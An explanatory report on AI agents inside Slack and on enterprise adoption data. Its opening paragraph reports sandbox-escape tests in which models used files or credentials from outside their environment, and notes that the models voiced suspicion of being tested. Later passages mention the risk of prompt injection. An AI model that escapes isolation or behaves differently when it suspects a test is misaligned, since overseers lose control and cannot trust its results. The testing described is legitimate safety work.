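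Anthropic has also tested whether its models will break out of the isolated environments that Cowork and Managed Agents depend on. It built more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberate weakness in the isolation, most of which were impossible to solve without escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, used files or credentials from outside its environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The test was designed to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in everyday tasks. Anthropic adds that the newest models voice suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which makes their good results harder to trust.

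Prompt injection also remains a risk. Anthropic trains its models to resist it and screens content for attacks, but says the chance of a successful attack is still "non-zero" and advises people not to give Cowork access to sensitive files.

Customers also depend on Anthropic to keep its models available. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to that model and to Mythos 5, and did not restore it until 1 July. On 30 November it retired Sonnet 4.5 from its API, and requests for that model then returned an error. A team that builds its report around one model should test a second before it needs a replacement.

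## Agents inside Slack

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents that a team can call from Slack. Salesforce owns Slack and has its own agents there. Slackbot is an assistant for individual employees, and Agentforce is a platform for building specialised agents. An outside company that puts an agent in Slack therefore depends on a competitor for access to conversations there.

### Why companies want their agents in chat

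Much of the work people give to agents starts as a message. For example, a salesperson reports that a customer is angry, a colleague adds that the delivery left late, and a manager approves a refund with a thumbs-up. Someone using an agent outside Slack has to copy the thread over or connect the agent to Slack. An agent in the channel can read the thread, ask the manager there for approval, and post the result for everyone following it.

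Slack's executives made this case for programmers in August 2026, when they launched Slack Code, which gives each coding task its own channel. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration with Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Someone reported a broken feature, and Devin investigated, proposed a fix and tested it in a browser. Partway through, a designer added a design file to the channel, and Devin used it. Slack archives each channel when the task is done, leaving a searchable record. Cognition's Jeff Wang said the company's sales team reports many of its bugs in Slack. That may be the best argument for chat, since few salespeople would open a coding tool to report a bug.

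The executives also argued that working in public protects against careless output, because colleagues can see it. This seems plausible for five engineers who know the code, but in a channel of 40 salespeople, each may assume that somebody else has checked the figures. Cognition said the number of code changes it merges had risen tenfold in a few months while its headcount grew by about 40%, but that number doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

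### How an outside agent gets in

Teams add an agent to Slack as an app. To add Claude, for example, a member with permission to install apps selects "Add to Slack" and approves the access the app requests, according to Slack.

Each permission is called a **scope**. For its question-answering bot, Brainfish lists `app_mentions:read`, which lets the bot detect its name in a message, and `chat:write`, which lets it reply. Brainfish says the bot can't read messages that don't mention it. An agent that joins in unprompted needs more scopes. Anthropic's *What the Claude Slack app can access* lists scopes for reading and posting in channels Claude belongs to, handling files, looking up users and searching public channels.

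Once a company has installed an app, Slack sends the app an **event** when something happens that it has permission to see, such as a new message. The app's own servers receive the event, run the model and send back a reply. Apps can also respond to emoji reactions and commands, which Thread, the maker of a ticketing tool, uses to trigger actions on tickets.

An agent also needs older messages to answer questions like "has this customer complained before?" It can fetch a channel's history or search. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access*, Claude's search covers all public channels in the workspace by default, including ones Claude hasn't been added to, but an owner can narrow this. The search leaves out private channels.

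Installing the Slack app does not give an agent access to Google Drive or a ticketing system. Someone has to connect those separately, and the products differ most in whose account the agent uses to reach them.

### What Slack lets developers do with messages

In May 2025, Slack sharply cut how fast some apps can read old messages. *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits apps sold outside the Slack Marketplace, the official app directory, to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. A company's own internal app can make at least 50 requests a minute and get up to 1,000 messages per request. Marketplace apps and existing installations of unlisted apps kept their earlier limits.

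Suppose the sales channel gets 200 messages each working day, or 4,400 a month. A newly installed unlisted app would need 294 requests and nearly five hours to read a month of messages, while the company's own app could do it in five requests.

Listing an app in the Marketplace is free, but Slack first reviews the app's security and the scopes it requests. Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) quotes guidelines that allow Slack to reject apps that export message data or have fewer than ten active workspaces. A start-up may therefore have to win its first ten customers while its app is still subject to the slower rate limit for unlisted apps.

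National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) says the revised terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and use of the data in large language models. Read literally, the third prohibition would stop Claude from summarising a thread, which Slack allows. Slack's earlier developer policy (2024) was narrower, prohibiting training a language model on data collected by apps. A developer should check the current terms before relying on either source.

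Slack offers its Real-time Search API so that apps can query messages when they need them instead of storing copies. Slack was still testing the API with selected partners when it announced the limits.

### Slackbot and Agentforce

**Slackbot** can find messages, draft documents and update Salesforce records. Salesforce's *Slackbot, the AI teammate for everyone* describes it as "powered by Claude" and says the models run inside Slack's private cloud. Employees can message it privately, tag it into a channel or schedule tasks, with up to 15 automatic runs a day.

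Slackbot has the same access as the person asking. If a trainee can't open a private channel, Slackbot won't use that channel to answer him. But if his manager asks a question in a channel they share, Slackbot's answer could show him information that only she can open.

Salesforce's *Slack Pricing* lists the Business+ plan, which includes Slackbot, at $18 per user a month and the Pro plan at $8.75. For a sales team of 40, the difference is $370 a month. Slack says Business+ members get 15 Slackbot messages a week each, while Enterprise+ members have no weekly limit. Techzine's *Salesforce will adjust Slackbot limit for Business subscription* called the allowance far too low, noting that many enterprise users have up to ten conversations a day.

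In April, Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris said he wanted everyone to be able to use Slackbot but didn't want to charge by usage, Techzine reported. Slack nevertheless offers extra usage through Flex Credits, according to its help pages, and Salesforce charges these credits for each action. Salesforce's slogan, *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter*, is fair for Enterprise customers but less accurate for Business+ teams that have used up their messages.

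**Agentforce** agents handle narrower jobs, such as sorting customer-service cases. An employee can ask one a question in Slack, or Slackbot can use one. ClickUp's *An Honest Review of Slack Agentic AI's Features & Capabilities* describes a sales rep who asks about a deal and gets its stage and latest notes from the customer record. ClickUp sells a competing product, but its example fits Salesforce's own description. Salesforce says that agents acting on Salesforce data in Slack have the same permissions as the employee using them.

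### Claude Tag

Anthropic launched **Claude Tag** on 23 June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026). It is a public beta for Team and Enterprise customers. A run starts when someone mentions @Claude in a channel, and it can also start on a schedule. Claude may also start work on a message that doesn't mention it, unless someone turns automatic replies off. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment created for each thread.

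Claude Tag makes it harder than OpenAI does to put one person's account behind a shared agent. Anthropic's *Agent identity* explains that in channels Claude uses service accounts that an owner of the company's Claude organisation sets up. Everyone in a channel gets the same access. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* suggests limiting that access to what the channel's least-privileged member may see. In a sales channel, that member might be a trainee.

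An employee can still let Claude use a personal connection for her own request. Claude asks her first, and other people in the thread can't use the connection for their requests. Claude can also hold a sensitive result for her to review before it posts. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can require this review for every such message, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*. If the head of sales used her own Drive connection to ask about northern discounts, she could catch the closure plan in review before 40 people read it.

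Slack users don't need a Claude seat to use Claude in channels. The company pays for usage from a shared balance. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* says that reading messages and deciding whether to reply cost nothing, so the company pays only for messages that lead to work. Anthropic publishes no guide to the cost of a typical task, so a team has to run a trial to find out. Enterprise customers should set a spend limit before the trial, because there is none by default.

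### Glean and other independent tools

Glean sells a search tool that covers many of a company's systems. In Slack it can answer when someone mentions it or when it detects a question. Glean's *Manage permissions and security* explains that two people looking at the same answer in a channel may see different results, depending on what each is allowed to open. The other agents largely leave it to the person asking or the administrator to keep an answer from showing people material they aren't allowed to open.

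Glean also has a Public Mode, in which the whole channel sees the same reply. Administrators can choose which connected sources these replies may draw on (Glean, *Enable Public Mode*), so they could include the price lists and leave out the finance director's files.

Independent tools also differ in how readily they respond. Agents from the automation company Workato answer only when mentioned unless the builder chooses "Every message posted", according to Workato's *Channel support*. This default is more cautious than Claude's.

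| | Slackbot | Agentforce | Claude Tag | Glean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A message, mention or schedule | An employee's question, or Slackbot | A mention, a schedule or Claude's own choice | A mention or a detected question |
| Where it runs | Slack's private cloud | Salesforce's platform | Anthropic's cloud | Glean's service, outside Slack |
| Whose permissions it uses | The asker's | The asker's | The channel's service accounts, or the asker's own with approval | Each reader's, or sources chosen for public replies |
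| How it is charged | Slack plan, with Flex Credits for extra use | The company's Salesforce contract | Usage, with an optional limit | A separate contract with Glean |

### From a complaint to a ticket and a reply

Suppose a salesman posts in his company's customer-issues channel: "Harbour Cafés says its last two orders came three days late. They want $400 back. Can someone sort this out?" The company keeps customer records in Salesforce and tracks tickets separately in Jira. It needs a ticket for the warehouse and a reply to the customer.

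The salesman tags Slackbot and asks for the ticket and the reply. Slackbot can look up the customer in Salesforce, create the ticket through its Jira connection and draft the reply. If he has connected his Gmail account, it can also email the reply for him. If the warehouse explained the delay in a private channel he doesn't belong to, the draft will leave out the explanation. A manager who belongs to that channel might get a better draft from the same request.

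Agentforce would suit the job better if the company handled complaints as Salesforce cases. An agent built for customer service could sort the complaint and suggest a response based on similar cases. With the tickets in Jira, the company would have to connect the two systems or have Slackbot pass the work between them.

Claude might pick up the complaint before anyone @mentions it. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* lists filing tickets and writing customer replies among Claude's common uses. Claude would post a checklist, open the ticket through the channel's service account and put a draft reply in the thread. The ticket would show Claude's account as its creator, so the warehouse would have to check the thread to find the salesman. A colleague could then write "offer $200 and free delivery instead", and Claude could revise the draft.

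If Harbour Cafés' buyer were a guest in that channel, Claude would not answer at all under Anthropic's default settings. This might puzzle the salesman, but it would keep the buyer from reading a draft offer before anyone had approved it.

Glean could find the refund policy and show where it came from. The company could handle the ticket with a tool like Thread, where an emoji reaction can trigger a ticket action and later updates appear in the Slack conversation. Someone has to notice the complaint first, but the same reaction always triggers the same step. A workspace agent would fall between these two tools, following the refund rules its builder wrote and using shared accounts.

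A person should read the reply before it goes out, whichever tool writes it, because the reply may admit fault or promise the $400. The complaint also comes from outside the company, so it could contain a prompt injection.

### Salesforce as host and competitor

Salesforce promoted Claude Tag on social media when it launched. This confused some Salesforce employees because Claude Tag competes with Slackbot and Agentforce, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026).

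Salesforce has good reasons to welcome its competitors anyway. It charges for Slack seats whichever agent people use, and a team that likes Claude has less reason to leave Slack if Claude works there. Slackbot runs on Claude, and the Slack pricing page names Anthropic and OpenAI among Slack's customers. *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (Constantin, 2026) lists both companies' assistants among Slack Code's founding partners. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was promoting a product called Claudeforce in September. But customers who get their sales records through Claude may see less need for Agentforce.

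Slack says it restricts data for security reasons, because bulk copies can expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private-channel membership. The risk is real, since an outside index that hasn't updated its permissions could still show an employee messages from a private channel she has left. But the rules also favour Salesforce commercially. Slackbot has direct access to the workspace's public messages, while a competitor that wants to search them must use an interface that Slack controls.

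Companies built around a stored index have the most to lose. The Information reported in June 2025 that Glean had told customers the new terms would stop it from indexing their Slack data or storing it long term. Claude Tag, which can search Slack when someone asks a question, fits those terms more easily.

Zulip, which makes a competing chat service, argued that Slack's limits effectively stop customers from building internal tools to process their own messages. The current version of Slack's page on the limits exempts internal apps, which contradicts Zulip's claim, but Slack has updated the page to clarify this point. Zulip's criticism is stronger for customers who would rather buy such a tool from a small company than build it.

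Salesforce also favours its own products in how it charges for Slackbot. For a team paying with Flex Credits, Slackbot's calls to outside MCP servers are billable, while calls to Salesforce's own servers aren't. Looking up Harbour Cafés in Salesforce through its MCP server would therefore cost nothing extra, but creating the ticket in Jira would use credits. The sums may be small, but they give the team a reason to move its tickets to Salesforce.

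Slack's 2022 developer terms barred the use of its APIs to "replicate or compete with the Services" (Slack, 2022). Slack has since replaced those terms, and a strict reading of that ban would be hard to reconcile with its promotion of Claude Tag. Slack says it still reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary against an app that breaks "the letter or spirit" of its platform rules. Cutting off Claude or ChatGPT would anger many paying customers, so smaller developers probably have more to fear from the "letter or spirit" clause. A team can protect itself by recording the complaint, the decision and the final reply in the ticket, so that it can change agents without losing the case history.

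## What customers, analysts and usage data show

Customers' published accounts of workspace agents do not include how often the agents get a report right or how much time people save once they have checked it. A sales team considering building its own metrics reporter would want both figures. Spending records, surveys and usage data include far more companies, but they cover AI products in general.

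### Five or six hours a week at Rippling

The best-known result comes from Rippling, which sells personnel software. In OpenAI's launch post, Ankur Bhatt of Rippling's AI engineering team said a sales consultant had built an agent "end to end without an engineering team". The agent researches customers, summarises recorded sales calls and posts a brief on each deal in the team's Slack. Bhatt said this work "used to take reps 5-6 hours a week".

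The quote is good evidence that someone outside engineering can build a useful agent. The time saving is harder to interpret because Bhatt didn't say whether the hours were per salesperson or for the whole team, or whether anyone had timed the work. The agent also covers "every deal", while the salespeople may have researched only the promising ones, so it may be doing more work than it replaced. Bhatt gave no error rate or cost, though the agents were free at launch.

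The time people spend reading the briefs could change the result a lot. Suppose a salesperson used to spend five and a half hours a week on research and now receives 15 briefs a week. If she needs eight minutes to read and check each one, that takes two hours, so the agent saves her three and a half, which would still be an excellent result. But if she finds a few briefs that mix up two customers, she may start replaying the calls to check the others and lose most of that saving.

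VentureBeat listed SoftBank Corp., Better Mortgage, BBVA and Hibob as other early testers but reported no results from them. The independent accounts described earlier are mostly complaints on support forums, so they don't show a typical experience either.

### OpenAI's own teams

OpenAI said an agent that drafts follow-up emails gave its salespeople more time with customers, but it didn't say how much more. It also said its accounting agent does parts of the month-end close in minutes, but that time covers only the agent's share of the work. OpenAI didn't report how long the same work took before or how long the accountants now spend reviewing it.

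OpenAI (2025) gave more numbers for an earlier assistant, GTM Assistant, a Slack tool that prepared its salespeople for meetings and answered their product questions. Before they had it, they often spent an hour preparing for a 30-minute call. OpenAI said the average salesperson exchanged 22 messages a week with the assistant and was 20% more productive, equivalent to about one extra day a week, but it didn't explain how it measured productivity.

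If that day is eight hours, each message would have to save about 22 minutes. That is plausible for a brief that replaces an hour of preparation, but less so for a quick question about a product. Product experts also checked samples of the assistant's answers every week and fixed the gaps, and it is unclear whether the 20% accounts for their time.

OpenAI is also unlike most companies that use its products. In its *Enterprise signals*, a study of business customers' usage up to June 2026, 95% of active users at OpenAI used plugins each week, compared with 9% at a typical customer. OpenAI's accountants can presumably also get help from the people who make the product. Their results show what a well-supported team can do with an agent, and a company that has just started using agents should expect less.

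### Later case studies are about other products

In early December, OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents*, its product page, still called the agents a research preview, more than six months after their general release. It included no customer results. OpenAI's newer case studies are about Codex and ChatGPT Work:

| Company | Work | Reported change | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
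| Stampli | Marketing material for a product launch | 243 hours cut to about 77 | Stampli's team, using a model of the old process |
| Basis | First-day onboarding of new staff | Two hours cut to 30 minutes | OpenAI gives no source |
| Clay | One employee's inbox | About an hour saved each night | Clay |
| Virgin Atlantic | Rewriting old code | Two weeks cut to 30 minutes | OpenAI gives no source |

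Stampli, which sells software for managing purchases and invoices, has the most detailed account. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT Work helps Stampli move ideas to market* (2026) defines the work, gives before and after figures, and notes that people reviewed everything customers would see. However, the "before" figure of 243 hours is the team's estimate of how long the launch would have taken without Codex. If the true figure were 180 hours, the work would have gone 2.3 times faster rather than 3.16 times.

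Clay's example is closest to the sales agents that OpenAI advertised in April. OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) describes a Clay employee who gave every customer account its own sub-agent, which updates a folder on the deal overnight. Each morning, a coordinating agent turns the updates into a short to-do list, with the evidence beside each suggestion. This design is sensible because she can check a suggestion without searching for its source. But it is one person's experiment, and neither Clay, which makes sales technology, nor Basis, which builds AI agents for accountants, is a typical employer.

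The Virgin Atlantic figure comes from OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which also says the airline's product teams now do weeks of competitive research in hours. As with the other cases, OpenAI gives no error rate.

Uber's decision to expand its pilot is a different kind of evidence from a customer quote. On 22 October, OpenAI announced that Uber would extend ChatGPT Work from a pilot of 1,000 employees to more than 30,000. Uber presumably liked the pilot's results, but the larger figure counts people with access, and it will take some months to learn how many of them use it.

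Published results also tend to be round numbers. AIUseCaseHub's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) collected 1,107 percentage improvements from public accounts of AI projects and found that 69.7% were multiples of five, compared with the 20% or so expected if last digits were evenly spread. This suggests that many companies estimated their results instead of measuring them, though a rounded claim can still be true. Basis's saving is exactly 75%. Stampli's comes to 68%, which looks more precise but depends on the modelled 243 hours.

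### What reviewers praised and doubted

Much of the launch coverage, including ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* and the article in The Decoder, mostly restated OpenAI's post. *OpenAI Workspace Agents Launch in ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026), *OpenAI Launches Shared AI Agents Designed to Automate Team Workflows* (Hodge, 2026) and VentureBeat's article all reprinted the same quote from one customer, Rippling.

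Reviewers liked that the agents could run code, work while people were away and belong to a team. VentureBeat was the most enthusiastic and prematurely announced the end of "babysitting" agents, even though the same article explained that the agents ask for approval before write actions by default.

Their doubts have held up better. VentureBeat called OpenAI's protection against prompt injection "not yet proven in the wild", and Hodge noted that OpenAI had given no specifics about it. OpenAI has since described its defences but has still not provided measurements.

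Cole, a content marketing executive who writes for UC Today, told buyers to watch the rollout, pricing, administrator controls and audit records. OpenAI completed the rollout in May and published prices in June. The controls and records are now fairly thorough for Enterprise customers but much more limited for Business customers. Cole also asked a harder question, whether the agents would "hold up inside messy, real-world workflows", and OpenAI has published nothing that answers it.

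VentureBeat and Hodge expected workspace agents to replace custom GPTs, as OpenAI had led them to believe, but OpenAI chose plugins as the replacement.

In SmarterX's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents Bring Codex to Knowledge Work*, founder Paul Roetzer said the agents could change his hiring plans for the year "if these things actually work", and estimated that one might do 100 hours of human work. He was guessing, because the agent had no record yet. SmarterX also teaches businesses about AI, so it gains when managers worry about falling behind. But Roetzer correctly predicted that by autumn the main platforms would let people without technical skills build agents. He also pointed out that most people had never built a custom GPT in nearly three years, which was a good reason to expect slow adoption. His most useful evidence was that SmarterX had used up its AI credits with another supplier, HubSpot,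 three days into the billing cycle.

Research firms have mostly commented on related OpenAI products rather than Workspace Agents, except for Holger Mueller's remark that OpenAI was a "fast follower". *OpenAI Frontier* (Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Futurum, discusses the platform OpenAI launched in February. It describes a widening gap between what models can do and what companies manage to do with them, and argues that agents need shared business information, their own identities and governance. The closure plan in the Slack channel is an example of what can happen when agents lack their own identities and governance.

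Gartner's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Work Is Not a Ready-to-Use HR Solution* (2026) warned heads of HR that using ChatGPT Work without proper governance would "incur massive costs". Gartner published the report on the day ChatGPT Work launched, so the warning is a forecast based on experience with other software. Gartner also sells governance advice. Still, the warning is consistent with OpenAI's default setting, which doesn't limit extra usage for Enterprise customers.

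### What companies pay for

The most recent data on the market comes from Ramp, an American company that handles businesses' card payments and expenses. Its economists can see which customers pay AI companies and how much.

| Share of Ramp's business customers paying | April 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 43.8% | 44.8% |

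Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gives the April figures, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives the August figures, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives the October figures. Some companies pay both suppliers. In October, 56.8% paid for some kind of AI.

Anthropic therefore took the lead in the month OpenAI launched workspace agents. This is weak evidence against the agents, because until July OpenAI offered them free to companies that already had a plan. Ramp's data would not distinguish a customer that built 50 agents in May from one that built none. OpenAI's share has grown since April, but little of that growth can be attributed to the agents either.

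Ramp's figures also miss some of the competition. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that the figures exclude free tools and AI features inside other software. A company whose staff use Gemini in Gmail might not be counted.

Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, less than the price of one Standard seat on ChatGPT Business. Firms in the top 10% spent $801 per employee, and those in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. The top 1% accounts for 80% of the business revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers.

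Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, possibly because companies are using the models in chatbots. Sales, finance, personnel and all other departments made up the remaining 14.7%. OpenAI intended four of its five example agents for this last group, so the market for them still looks small by spending.

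But the use of agents can grow quickly with little change in spending, because some agents cost very little to run and token prices are falling. The metrics reporter costs about $29 a year on one of OpenAI's dollar contracts, which is what a top 1% firm spends on one employee in roughly half an hour of working time. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens had dropped 21% in a month, and Ramp had heard from companies that now make cheaper models the default for all staff.

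### Do agents work on Sundays?

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concluded from Ramp's records that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. If agents were doing much of the work unattended, businesses would use a lot of AI at weekends. Sunday's share of the week's tokens instead fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%.

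This is strong evidence against the idea that AI "software factories" already run day and night at most companies. It is weaker evidence about office agents, because many of them aren't needed on a Sunday. The metrics reporter starts automatically at nine on Friday, and an agent in Slack is busiest when people are posting, so both would look like ordinary weekday use.

Sunday use can also grow while its share falls. If businesses used twice as many tokens overall in 2026, Sunday use would have risen by 29% even as its share dropped from 9.8% to 6.3%. Employees handing over more work on weekdays would produce this pattern. The start time of each run, and whether a person or a schedule started it, would be better evidence than the day of the week.

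### Surveys, token counts and the agents that last

The largest survey cited here is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. That was too early to capture much use of workspace agents, and ChatGPT Work did not yet exist.

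Even within this survey, the share of respondents scaling agents depends on the question asked. About 36% of respondents worked for large organisations, so the weighted average of the two shares is roughly 28%. Yet ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* quotes the report as finding that about two in ten had reached the scaling phase "across their organization" with agents, compared with 47% for chatbots. Some companies are probably scaling agents in only one or two departments. In IDM's figures for single departments, the highest share is 12%, for IT, followed by 11% for knowledge management, which includes finding and organising a company's documents.

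In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. The share reporting job cuts was about half the share that had predicted them in the previous year's survey.

VentureBeat put a smaller set of questions only to people whose organisations already use autonomous agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% let agents change live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Companies rarely change their rules that fast, so some of the drop may come from differences in who answered. The question also combines current practice with plans, which companies can easily abandon.

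OpenAI measured its customers' usage directly instead of surveying them. It found that only 3% of weekly users at typical customers used skills, compared with 19% at the customers with the heaviest use. Since skills hold a team's procedures, most companies seem not to have reached the stage where colleagues share agents.

The same study found that in June the heaviest users generated 8.3 times as many tokens per person as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. Usage became more unequal across the market, but the finding can't show that any particular company pulled ahead, because OpenAI re-ranks its customers every month and the top companies in June may not be the same ones as in January. Heavy use also doesn't make a company successful by itself. In a companion study of American public companies, OpenAI found that those using its enterprise product were already larger and invested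 more in research than nonusers.

Very little data covers what happens to agents after the first few months. *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026) reports that 71% of people surveyed said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term use. This is a share of people, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for agents, and it means little unless we know who answered. By contrast, AIUseCaseHub reports that 97% of the 153 AI projects from 2023 that it could judge still have live public evidence. But companies publicise their successes, and an old press release can stay online long after the project has ended.

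These sources disagree partly because they count different stages of adoption:

| Stage | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 56.8% (Kharazian) | Ramp's business customers that pay for any AI |
| Built | Nearly 40 million (Microsoft) | Agents that customers registered in Agent 365 |
| Ran | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Respondents who report scaling agents |
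| Kept | 71% (Sellers) | People who say fewer than half of their department's agents last |

Accurate figures can support calling the same agent project a success or a failure. For example, a company might buy ChatGPT Business, and its staff might build 20 agents in the free period, use three of them regularly in the autumn and still be using one at Christmas. Ramp would count the company as a paying customer from the first month, and a registry would list 20 agents. The company's answer to McKinsey would depend on whether the respondent knew about the three agents in regular use.

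### Testing an agent on office work

None of these sources measures how often an agent completes an office task correctly. OpenAI says agents have progressed more slowly in office work than in programming because code comes with tests that make the output easier to check, while much office work is hard to specify and has no clear standard for a correct result. The metrics reporter's tasks include both kinds of work.

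General tests of AI models on professional tasks, such as GDPval, which OpenAI uses to guide its research, can help a company choose a model. They are much less useful for predicting how a workspace agent will perform, because the agent's results also depend on the team's instructions, the account it uses, what it has saved in memory and changes to its data, such as a renamed column.

Long tasks are also less reliable than their individual steps. If each of the six steps in the Friday run described earlier succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run would succeed 0.98⁶ = 89% of the time, and the team would get about six bad reports a year. In practice an agent can notice an error and try again, which improves the odds, but the errors it misses do the most harm.

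Trying the agent for two months won't reveal much about errors this rare. Even after eight perfect Friday reports, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 52 perfect reports, that upper limit drops to about 6%. The analyst can test a year of reports without waiting a year by extending her test on past weeks to all of last year, for about $29.

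The test would give her an error rate, but she would also need to know whether the agent saves time. OpenAI's advice to business leaders, in its article on Basis and Clay, is to record a baseline before starting and then track exceptions and the time people spend reviewing, as well as quality and cost. For a weekly report, the calculation is simple:

> time saved = old time − (checking + failure rate × repair time + upkeep)

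Suppose the weekly report used to take the analyst 90 minutes. Now she spends 10 minutes checking it, one report in ten needs an hour of repairs (6 minutes per report on average), and maintaining the agent takes 15 minutes a week. She saves 90 − (10 + 6 + 15) = 59 minutes a week. If checking takes 40 minutes because she has to rebuild the totals herself, she saves 29 minutes.
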